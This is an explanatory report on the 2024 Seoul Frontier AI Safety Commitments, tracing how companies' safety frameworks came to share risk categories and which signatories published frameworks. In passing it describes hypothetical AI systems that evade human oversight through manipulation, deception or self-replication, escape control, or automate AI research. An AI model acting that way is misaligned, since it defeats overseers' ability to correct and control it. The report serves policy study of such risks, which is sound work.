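# The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the spread of a common list of catastrophic AI risks

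## What did the companies promise at Seoul?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are a voluntary pledge on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Sixteen AI developers signed it on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, and four more joined in February 2025. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework would explain how the company assesses severe risks from its most capable models and when it would hold a model back. The governments of the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea obtained and announced the signatures, but the pledge was not legally binding.

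Seoul was the second meeting in a series. At the first, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration on the dangers of the most advanced AI. The United States and China were among them. Korea agreed there to co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months, and France agreed to host the next in-person meeting, according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). The Korean event grew to two days. Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol and British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak co-chaired an online session for world leaders, and the next day ministers from the two countries chaired talks with other governments, companies and researchers. The French meeting, the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 with India as co-chair, according to the French Foreign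 Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025).

Four large developers had already agreed at Bletchley to give the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* noted, citing Politico's reporting from late April 2024, that three of the four had yet to provide that access. Under the Seoul pledge, each company would at least publish a text setting out its limits, which outsiders could check.

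### Frontier AI, frameworks and thresholds

The pledge covers only frontier AI. The full text, preserved in AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), defines this as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. Under this definition, the threshold rises as models improve, and a signatory whose best model is far behind the leading ones has some room to argue that it has nothing to report yet.

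A safety framework typically consists of if-then commitments, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks to which over 100 experts contributed. For example, if tests show that a model can give novices meaningful help in making and using a biological weapon, the developer tightens its security, restricts access and monitors use in real time.

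The "if" half of such a sentence needs a risk category, meaning a named kind of severe harm. One category is cyberattacks, which AI could automate or strengthen against targets such as power grids and hospitals. Another is CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, which a model might help non-experts build. A third is automated AI research, in which AI does the work of AI researchers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes it as research at the level of a human expert that accelerates AI development. The fear is that progress would then move faster than the safeguards. A fourth is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

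The "if" half also needs a threshold, the point at which a company says that extra safeguards, or a halt, become necessary. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI (2024)* separates thresholds for what a model can do from thresholds for the likelihood and severity of harm a company will accept. A developer with a capability threshold might promise to add safeguards once a model can walk a beginner through growing a known pathogen. A developer with a risk threshold would have to estimate the yearly chance of, say, an attack that kills a thousand people, and state the highest chance it will accept. Companies had mostly been choosing capability thresholds, and it was unclear whether these kept the risk at an acceptable level. The Seoul text permits either kind, along with thresholds that depend on the safeguards in place or on where and how people use the model. Its only condition is that it should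 be possible to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

### The eight commitments

The text groups eight numbered commitments under three outcomes. Commitments I to V cover managing risk, VI covers accountability inside the company, and VII and VIII cover transparency.

Under commitment I, companies assess a frontier model's risks throughout its life, always before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, where it operates, and how well safeguards reduce the risks from both use and misuse. Where appropriate, they should also consider results from independent evaluators and their home governments.

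Commitment II is the core of the pledge. Companies set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and then monitor their models, including how close each one is to crossing. Four further expectations come attached:

- The company should take input on its thresholds from "trusted actors", including its home government as appropriate.
- The thresholds should align with relevant international agreements to which that government is a party.
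- The company should explain how it decided on them.
- It should give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk.

The text says companies *will* set thresholds but only that they *should* do everything on that list, which is weaker. It doesn't define a trusted actor, so each company can pick its own advisers. It defines the home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters, so a Chinese signatory would turn to Beijing and a French one to Paris, with no common body in between. Some reporting missed that the companies had promised to set their own thresholds. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* referred to "specific agreed-upon thresholds" that the companies would define with governments and others before the French summit, as though the result would be one set of limits for everybody.

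Under Commitment III, each company promised to explain how it would find and apply safeguards to keep risk within its thresholds. The commitment's examples are changing a model's behaviour and strongly securing unreleased weights, the numerical parameters that someone could use to run the model if they stole them.

Under Commitment IV, each company sets out in advance the process it will follow if a model reaches a threshold. The company applies its safeguards, estimates the risk that remains, and continues developing and deploying the model only if it judges that risk to be below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This goes further than the summary that Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, gave as the summit closed. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, she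 described thresholds beyond which companies would not release their models, but the signatories had also agreed not to develop them.

The value of commitment IV is debatable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China (2025)* treats it as a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of the commercial pressure to deploy. The wording supports that reading, but the company that must stop also chooses the threshold, tests the model and estimates the residual risk, and a developer that sets its threshold high enough will never reach it. Commitment IV is also hard to apply to capability thresholds. A filter that blocks dangerous questions lowers the risk from a model without changing what the underlying model can do, so a model that has crossed a capability threshold stays above it with the filter on. Companies with capability thresholds have tended to treat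 them as triggers for safeguards, but commitment IV doesn't specify how much safeguarding is sufficient, so they must decide that themselves.

In Commitment V, the companies promise to keep investing in the work required by the first four commitments and to take account of emerging best practice, international standards and science. In Commitment VI, they promise to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out the first five.

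The two commitments on transparency leave companies wide discretion. Under commitment VII, companies report publicly on how they are implementing the pledge, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld details with trusted actors such as their home governments. Under commitment VIII, they explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public are involved in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. A company could satisfy that wording by stating that it involves no outsiders.

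The commitments also include two passages before the numbered list. In the first, the signatories affirm a set of existing good practices, including red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), protection against insider threats, and tools that let people tell when AI has made a picture or a recording. In the second, they note that the science is still developing and that their approaches to the commitments may change, in which case they will publish the change and their reasons. A company can therefore change its published thresholds without breaking the pledge.

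### The signatories

The UK government's press release of 21 May 2024, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists the sixteen original companies. On 7 February 2025, the government added four more to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

| Headquarters | Signed 21 May 2024 | Added 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
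| China | Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.AI |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

Cohere is sometimes listed under the wrong region. Infosecurity Magazine grouped it with Mistral as a European company, while Jackson (2024), in *AI Seoul Summit*, correctly listed it as Canadian. The error affects regional comparisons because Mistral is the only European company in the group.

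The twenty signatories are a mixed group. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete to build the world's most capable models. Samsung is mainly an electronics manufacturer, and the Technology Innovation Institute is a research body in Abu Dhabi that developed the Falcon language models. The four that signed late are just as varied, according to descriptions by MLex (2025), a regulatory news service. NVIDIA chiefly designs the chips on which others train and run their models. Magic, in California, is trying to build human-level AI by automating research and coding. MiniMax makes chatbots that play characters, as well as models that handle more than text, and 01.AI, which the investor Kai-Fu Lee founded, specialises in open-source language models. These four signed on a Friday, three days before the start of the summit that was the deadline for publishing a framework.

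MiniMax and 01.AI raised the number of Chinese signatories from one to three. The Chinese government, by contrast, sent representatives to Seoul but did not sign the declaration that other countries issued there, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow (2025)*, a history of British AI policy.

### What the pledge leaves out

The pledge sets no penalty for a company that signs and publishes nothing, or that publishes a framework and ignores it. Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni whom Jackson quoted that week, said he had seen no mention of consequences and thought incentives were extremely important. Fran Bennett, then interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to companies deciding for themselves what is dangerous and what to do about it, and wanted regulation with "some teeth". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs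 the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the pledge in the government's press release but added that regulatory measures would have to accompany it. When Computer Weekly asked the UK technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

The commitments also give nobody the job of checking whether a company follows its framework. The text mentions outside evaluators only with the qualifiers "as appropriate" or "if at all". In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still found no standardised external audits of whether developers follow their frameworks. The Korean journalist 유 (2026) reported in October, in *오픈AI·앤트로픽·메타, AI 안전도 '감사' 받는다···이사회까지 책임 확대*, that six of the Seoul signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI) had since signed a separate voluntary agreement at the White House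 that includes outside audits and oversight by company boards.

The companies did not agree to common thresholds at Seoul, although Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher who supported the pledge, asked on the day of the signing for thresholds that work across companies and countries. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds (2026)* argues that when outsiders cannot compare or audit the companies' thresholds, a developer can justify releasing a model quickly while claiming to honour much the same commitments as its competitors.

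The companies promised to deal with "severe risks" and to test for "severe and novel threats", but the pledge does not list which ones. A few of its good practices imply particular harms, such as the theft of model weights or fake images, but it does not require companies to set thresholds for these harms in particular. Governments were more specific in a separate statement the next day, which mentioned chemical and biological weapons and AI that evades human oversight.

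Commitment II nonetheless pushed every signatory towards a list, since a company can hardly give examples of intolerable risk without naming some kind of harm. Each company could choose which harms to name. In the announcement, Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, praised a growing focus on "the most pressing concerns", and named disinformation, data security, bias and keeping humans in the loop. Cohere's framework later differed from most of the others, which covered similar dangers. METR found that the most common dangers in the twelve frameworks that signatories had published by December 2025 were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, none of which appears in the Seoul commitments.

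## If the pledge names no risks, where did the shared list come from?

Most of the list is older than the pledge. By May 2024, a White House agreement, British government guidance and the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all covered biological weapons and cyberattacks. Neither government had listed automated AI research, which spread instead through METR and the companies' own frameworks.

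### The White House commitments of July 2023

The earliest of these texts is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a set of voluntary commitments that seven AI companies made in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The first of the eight commitments is to red-team new models, and in doing so the companies agreed to give "significant attention" to five areas:

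- "Bio, chemical, and radiological risks", such as lower barriers to developing or using weapons
- "Cyber capabilities", such as help with finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- "The effects of system interaction and tool use", including control of physical systems
- the capacity of models to copy themselves, or "self-replicate"
- "Societal risks, such as bias and discrimination"

The list omits nuclear weapons and automated AI research, and it includes discrimination alongside biological weapons. The companies promised to test for these risks and publish reports on the results, but they did not commit to setting thresholds or to stopping at any point.

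The Seoul pledge reuses this text. In AGORA's copy of the pledge, the paragraph on existing good practices covers the same eight subjects in the same order, often in the same words.

| White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming "in areas including misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns, such as bio, cyber" | Red-teaming "for severe and novel threats" |
| "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights" | Identical |
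| "Incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities" | "incentivize third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities" |
| "mechanisms that enable users to understand if audio or visual content is AI-generated" | Identical |
| "help address society's greatest challenges" | "help address the world's greatest challenges" |

The main change is in the first row, where the drafters replaced a list of named risks with a general phrase. The pledge gives no reason. The Seoul group included companies from China, the Gulf, Korea and France, and a phrase without examples may have been easier for all of them to agree to, but that is a guess.

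### The British request before Bletchley

In September 2023 Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. They did so on 27 October, five days before it opened. The UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The government's page collecting the policies, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), also lists Inflection. All seven later signed at Seoul, Google DeepMind through its parent company, Google. By then they had already published safety policies to meet one summit deadline.

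On the same day, the UK Government published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), guidance on what such policies might contain. It covers nine areas, six of which come from the July 2023 commitments. One of the additions was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company sets risk thresholds in advance, commits to safeguards at each one, assesses the risk that remains, and prepares to pause if the safeguards are not ready.

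Commitments II to IV of the Seoul pledge follow the same sequence, and the two documents define frontier AI in nearly the same words. The guidance suggests that companies tell governments "how, if at all, third parties are involved" in managing risk, and commitment VIII uses the same hedge, "how, if at all", about outsiders. The UK co-hosted the Seoul summit, so the pledge's overlap with its earlier guidance is unsurprising.

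The guidance did give examples of dangerous capabilities: offensive cyber operations, deception and manipulation, and help with "developing, designing, acquiring, or using biological, chemical, or radiological weapons". The White House text has the same four activities and three kinds of weapon. The guidance treated autonomous replication separately, as an example of developers being unable to control a model, and recommended testing for societal harms such as bias. Its examples did not include automated AI research.

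The UK Government said it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies", but outsiders used its guidance as a standard. *AI Safety Policies*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, counted 42 recommended practices in the guidance and found that the leading companies were falling short. The Seoul pledge then adopted much of the guidance's procedure but not its examples of what to test for.

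### METR and the three earlier frameworks

The idea of a policy that ties safeguards to a model's capabilities came largely from METR. In September 2023, METR was still called ARC Evals and was part of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit it left that December. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described a document in which a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to deploy its models or make them more capable.

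METR published this description on 26 September, a week after the first such policy took effect at Anthropic. But Anthropic (2023) wrote its policy "in the spirit of" a framework that the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were already developing, and thanked ARC Evals for its advice.

METR used two dangers as detailed examples. One was a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. The other was "autonomous replication and adaptation", an AI system's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. METR discussed automated AI research more briefly, as a capability that might require protections far beyond anything available, and suggested that a developer might commit to an indefinite pause in that case.

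Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each turned the idea into a framework before the Seoul summit. Their lists overlapped but were not the same.

Anthropic limited its policy to catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and left misinformation, bias and toxicity to other work. It thought such harm could come from people misusing a model, for instance for CBRN or cyber threats, or from models that act and replicate on their own. It modelled its "AI safety levels" on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. A model would reach the next level, ASL-3, if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic was starting with tests for biological weapons and expected to develop tests for the other CBRN and cyber threats later. Automated AI research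 appeared only in an "early guess" about ASL-4.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December and tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, persuasion and model autonomy. Two months earlier, in its reply to the British request, OpenAI had given almost the same list, with autonomous replication and adaptation in place of model autonomy. The framework put both replication and AI research under model autonomy. OpenAI feared that a model able to do AI research without people could set off an "intelligence explosion", a runaway cycle in which AI improves itself.

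OpenAI wanted its categories to be the minimal set of "tripwires" that would have to be crossed before any catastrophe it could reasonably envision, though it called the list "almost certainly not exhaustive". It also separated the categories so that it could assign specialists and design safeguards for each, and it wanted to keep the list short. The boundaries between categories therefore partly reflected how OpenAI organised its work, and another company could have drawn them elsewhere.

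Google DeepMind published last, on 17 May, four days before the companies signed at Seoul (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*). Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company would discuss the framework at the summit. The *Frontier Safety Framework* covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development, which the company said it chose based on preliminary analyses. Google DeepMind was the only one of the three to give AI research its own category, which a contemporary review, *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, welcomed. Another review, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, reported that the company was still considering whether to add chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

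The frameworks in force on 21 May 2024 compare as follows.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes, tested first | Yes, within CBRN | Yes |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes, tests to follow | Yes, within CBRN | Under consideration |
| Cyberattacks | Yes, tests to follow | Yes | Yes |
| Autonomy and self-replication | Yes | Yes | Yes |
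| Automated AI research | Early guess for a later level | Yes, within model autonomy | Yes |
| Persuasion | No | Yes | No |

All three companies thus covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication. In METR's later count, automated AI research replaced self-replication on the shared list, although a reader in May 2024 would probably have expected later companies to adopt the same three risks.

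### The ministers' examples

On 22 May, the day after the companies signed, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the statement, which gives two examples of severe risk. One is a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, whether by getting around safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by replicating and adapting without human approval.

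The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers on proposals for thresholds before the Paris summit. The UK government said this was the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI.

Signing the pledge did not mean accepting the ministers' examples, but commitment II links the two indirectly by tying thresholds to international agreements. The ministers cited two such agreements, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, so a company that took the commitment seriously would have had reason to include both kinds of weapon.

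Even so, the statement explains little of the later list. It does not mention cyberattacks, which most of the later frameworks cover, or automated AI research, which many of them cover. The three existing frameworks already included biological weapons. China did not sign this statement either, so Zhipu.ai's home government had not endorsed even these two examples.

### How three frameworks became a template

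A signatory that had no framework in May 2024 had less than nine months to publish one, and the pledge left it to find its own thresholds and examples. It could hire specialists and work out from scratch which dangers its models might pose, or it could start from what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written.

Starting from those three frameworks was quicker than writing one from scratch, and the hosts had indicated that existing frameworks would count. The UK government wrote in its summary of the pledge that leading developers would publish frameworks "unless they have already done so". A company that closely followed one of the three could therefore expect to meet the pledge.

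METR then made the three frameworks easier to use as models. In a September 2023 post, it had hoped that third parties would soon compare companies' policies, and in August 2024 it published such a comparison, the first version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR presented the passages it had collected as expanding on the "high-level objectives" of the Seoul commitments.

The updated edition of November 2024 shows how closely METR tied the comparison to the pledge. METR began by quoting the main wording of commitments I to IV. It then introduced the three frameworks as existing examples that contained those elements, and sorted their contents under eight themes:

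- the dangers covered
- security for model weights
- safeguards on deployment
- conditions for halting development and deployment
- tests that draw out a model's full capabilities
- the timing and frequency of tests
- accountability
- how the policy may change

METR listed four capabilities under the first theme: help with biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, automated AI research and autonomous replication. A company drafting its own framework could find a danger, a rationale, a test and sample wording in about three pages on biological weapons. There METR explained why novices with access to a capable model might be dangerous, citing published studies, described the tests OpenAI had run on its o1 models, and quoted the relevant thresholds from all three companies.

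METR's method also shaped the list. METR looked for elements that several companies shared, so persuasion, which only OpenAI tracked, was not among the four. OpenAI later dropped it too, saying in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion outside the framework. Bias and discrimination, which both governments had included in 2023, were also absent. Automated AI research, by contrast, got its own heading, as biological weapons did.

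The examples changed while companies were still writing their policies. Anthropic replaced its first policy on 15 October 2024, and the November edition quotes the new version, which set thresholds for CBRN weapons and for autonomous AI research. In June 2024, Anthropic's policy covered AI research in a speculative passage near the end. By November, AI research was one of its two main thresholds, and companies still had three months before the Paris deadline. This probably helps explain why automated AI research became more common than its position in May 2024 would suggest.

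METR presented the document as a description of existing practice and did not tell signatories to adopt the four capabilities. The next year it went further and released the text of a complete framework into the public domain (METR, 2025). The August 2025 version came after the Paris deadline, so it cannot account for the frameworks companies published in time for the summit.

Signatories also had help from the UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, which organised an invitation-only conference for companies and researchers as a "Road to France" event. In its call for submissions, *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, the institute described the pledge as "only the first step" because the science was young, and said the meeting would speed up the design of frameworks. Discussions at such a meeting could spread a category from one company to another without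 leaving a trace in the published documents.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, also published reports on safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) cites these reports, along with METR's work and the British guidance.

### Who copied whom?

Some of the influence on the three earlier frameworks is documented. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals. OpenAI linked to METR's post when it credited other organisations for their work on responsible scaling policies, and it described its own framework as one way of meeting its July 2023 commitments. Google DeepMind wrote in *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, the discussion forum version of its announcement, that its framework "follows the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling", using the British government's term.

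The government and the others also influenced each other. METR noted that Donelan had already discussed responsible scaling in a speech. The UK Government thanked the Alignment Research Center for contributing to its guidance, and showed the guidance to the companies before publishing it.

Shared phrases are further evidence. METR used "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a technical term for its own research in September 2023. By the end of October, the phrase was in the British guidance and in OpenAI's reply to the British request, and the following May it was in a statement by ministers from 27 countries. People who independently worried about AI that copies itself would be unlikely to settle on the same four words.

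The shared numbers are even harder to explain as chance. Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that accounts for better techniques. It aimed for a sixfold safety margin. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 called for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of further training, also with a sixfold margin, according to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*. Nothing about biological weapons or cyberattacks makes six the right number. The resemblance suggests that Google DeepMind borrowed the figures, which may have come from Anthropic or from a source that both companies used.

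It is less clear that companies copied the risk categories themselves. METR's example of biological weapons drew on biologists' papers that any company could read. The White House had asked about biological and cyber risks before any of the three frameworks existed, and governments had treated chemical and biological weapons as a special danger for decades. Several companies could have started from the same concerns and arrived at similar lists without reading one another's work.

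The same doubt applies to the signatories that published after Seoul. The dates show that they could have used the three frameworks and METR's comparison, and matching phrases or test intervals would make it likely that they did. A matching list of dangers is weaker evidence, because a company might have reached the same list without copying, by consulting the same biologists and security specialists. Even clear proof of copying would not show whether a company found the reasons convincing or wanted to resemble the leading developers.

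## Who published a framework, and did signing make the difference?

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework by March 2025, the month after the deadline, and METR counted the same twelve in December 2025. The deadline probably led some companies to publish earlier. It is much harder to show that the pledge produced frameworks that would not otherwise exist, because companies already working on severe risks were among the most likely to sign.

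### The record, company by company

The table shows when each signatory first published a framework and how that date compares with the Paris deadline of 10 February 2025. The scores come from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) and apply to the versions assessed in that paper. The team, from the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

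| Signatory | Country | First framework | Paris deadline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | September 2023 | Met before Seoul | 34% |
| OpenAI | US | December 2023 | Met before Seoul | 33% |
| Google (DeepMind) | US | May 2024 | Met before Seoul | 20% |
| Naver | South Korea | Mid-2024 | Met | 10% |
| Magic | US | Mid-2024 | Met before signing | 11% |
| Meta | US | February 2025 | Met in the last week | 21% |
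| G42 | UAE | February 2025 | Close to the deadline | 24% |
| Microsoft | US | February 2025 | Close to the deadline | 18% |
| Amazon | US | February 2025 | Close to the deadline | 18% |
| Cohere | Canada | February 2025 | Close to the deadline | 8% |
| xAI | US | February 2025, as a draft | Close to the deadline; final version in August 2025 | 16% |
| NVIDIA | US | By March 2025 | Close to the deadline | 16% |
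| IBM | US | None for severe risks | Missed | – |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | None for severe risks | Missed | – |
| Inflection AI | US | None | Missed | – |
| Mistral AI | France | None | Missed | – |
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | None | Missed | – |
| Zhipu.ai | China | None | Missed | – |
| MiniMax | China | None | Missed | – |
| 01.AI | China | None | Missed | – |

The exact publication day is uncertain for the companies marked "close to the deadline". In March 2025, METR linked to a Cohere file dated that February, an Amazon file with 7 and 9 February in its name, and an xAI draft dated 20 February. A file name does not prove when a document first went online, and xAI's draft may have replaced an earlier one.

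Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the most recent check on the missing frameworks, grades nine large developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. It found no framework from Mistral or from Zhipu.ai, which now calls itself Z.ai. The institute's earlier *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed Z.ai's framework as published. That was probably a mistake, since METR and Stelling's team both listed Z.ai among the companies that had published none. For the other six companies without a framework, the table uses METR's list from December 2025.

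Overall, 12 of the 20 companies (60%) published a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first frameworks before Seoul, so the pledge cannot have caused those. Without these three, 9 of 17 companies (53%) published one.

Nine of the eleven US signatories published a framework, against three of the nine with headquarters elsewhere. Among companies without an earlier framework, the gap narrows to six of eight against three of nine. Chance could account for some of the difference in groups this small. If the nine later publishers had been drawn at random from these seventeen companies, six or more would have been American about 11% of the time. The American group also contains most of the largest developers, so size may matter more than nationality.

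### What counts as a framework

IBM and Samsung are borderline cases. METR's March 2025 comparison said both had published "similar documents" in response to the Seoul pledge, but did not include them in its twelve. METR explained in its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, that IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices without a framework for severe risks, and that Samsung's framework concerned AI that runs on devices. Counting both would raise the total to fourteen of twenty. Published counts of the companies that broke their promise also differ because of these two. Stelling and colleagues name six, leaving out IBM and Samsung, while *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts eight.

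METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks. Those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA had none, though the pledge permits other kinds of threshold. By December 2025, only six companies, or 30% of the signatories, had put commitment IV, the central promise to stop, into writing. The frameworks of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI set conditions for halting both development and deployment. The Future of Life Institute has since found that all of these companies except G42 and Microsoft weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally.

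SaferAI's scores also suggest that the later frameworks are thinner. The three earlier ones average 29%, while the nine that followed Seoul average 16%. Companies writing mainly to meet a deadline might well produce shorter, vaguer frameworks, but the three earlier companies also had more time to revise theirs and larger safety teams than a company such as Magic. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which has the highest score of the nine.

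The scores are low partly because Stelling's team used an aspirational standard from industries with decades of practice. The team also judged only the text of each framework, so a company with good unpublished practices could score badly, and a company could score well for commitments it doesn't keep. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. xAI had also dropped specific capability thresholds that were in its draft framework, and Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded the draft thresholds.

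### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, published the first systematic grades in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. The tracker gave each of the sixteen original signatories a letter grade based on the quality of the company's written commitments and, where there was evidence, how far the company had carried them out. It did not cover the four companies that signed in February 2025.

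Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project announced that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Six received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The Midas Project judged the thresholds vague and incomplete even at companies with established frameworks, including OpenAI. It was more positive about how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic covered dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that act on their own.

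Ten of the original sixteen signatories published a framework. The Midas Project's ten is not a count of missing frameworks, since it included Meta, which had published one, and xAI, which had a draft, as well as Mistral, which had nothing. The six Fs match the number of original signatories without a framework for severe risks, although the announcement does not list who received them.

SaferAI later reached a similar conclusion about the thresholds, using a more detailed method than one campaigning group's letter grades, which are a matter of judgement. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them.

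### Did the deadline change the timing?

Publications clustered around the deadline, as we would expect if it mattered. Of the nine companies that published after Seoul, two did so in mid-2024 and the other seven around February 2025. METR's comparisons from March and December 2025 cover the same twelve companies, so no new company published in those nine months.

The cluster of publications around the Paris summit is good evidence that the summit affected when companies published. Growing concern about AI would not easily explain the timing. Models kept improving through 2025, so if rising risk had been the main reason to publish, we would expect some of the remaining eight companies to have published too.

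The timing is weaker evidence that the summit affected whether companies published. If Microsoft had already planned to release a framework in the summer of 2025 and moved it forward to February, the dates would look the same as if it had written one only because of the pledge. Either way, there would be a burst of publications before the summit and fewer afterwards.

Companies might also have published in 2025 because of the summit rather than because they had signed. Seven companies had published policies for the Bletchley summit at the British government's request, without a pledge, so a public request, a date and an audience of ministers might have been enough again.

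The four late signatories show why it matters whether a company signed or wrote its framework first. Magic's policy was already several months old when the company signed on 7 February 2025, so signing cannot have prompted it. NVIDIA signed the same day and had published its framework by March, but it may have had a text ready before signing. MiniMax and 01.AI also signed, but neither had published a framework by December.

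### Signatories and non-signatories

A fair test would compare companies that signed with similar companies that did not. The nine developers covered by the Future of Life Institute allow a small comparison of this kind. By June 2026, five of the seven signatories had published a framework, while the two non-signatories, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had not.

However, DeepSeek and Alibaba are both Chinese, and none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework either, so the comparison within China gives no sign that signing made a difference. DeepSeek and Alibaba had also joined a Chinese industry pledge in December 2024 that committed them to safety assessments before release.

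Among four companies the institute graded, signing at Seoul without having a safety framework also brought no visible advantage. The institute's expert panel marked each company's framework or, if it had none, other evidence of how the company managed risk. Z.ai, which signed, and Alibaba, which did not, both received a D-. Mistral and DeepSeek both received an F, although only Mistral had signed.

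The companies that made the 2023 White House commitments provide a second comparison group. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists sixteen of them, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. Ten of the sixteen also signed at Seoul, and eight of those ten published a safety framework. The other six, Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, did not sign at Seoul, and none is among METR's twelve. Excluding the three companies that published before Seoul, five of the seven remaining signatories published a framework, compared with none of the six non-signatories.

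That is a large difference between companies that had all made a similar promise to the same government. It could exist even if the Seoul pledge had no effect, because the two groups build different products. Salesforce and Palantir mainly sell business software, and Stability AI is best known for generating images, so they had less reason to sign a pledge about the most capable general-purpose models or to write a framework for them.

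Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit that is not one of the twenty signatories, released a framework with the social enterprise Concordia AI in July 2025 as an example for developers to adopt. METR's count does not include it.

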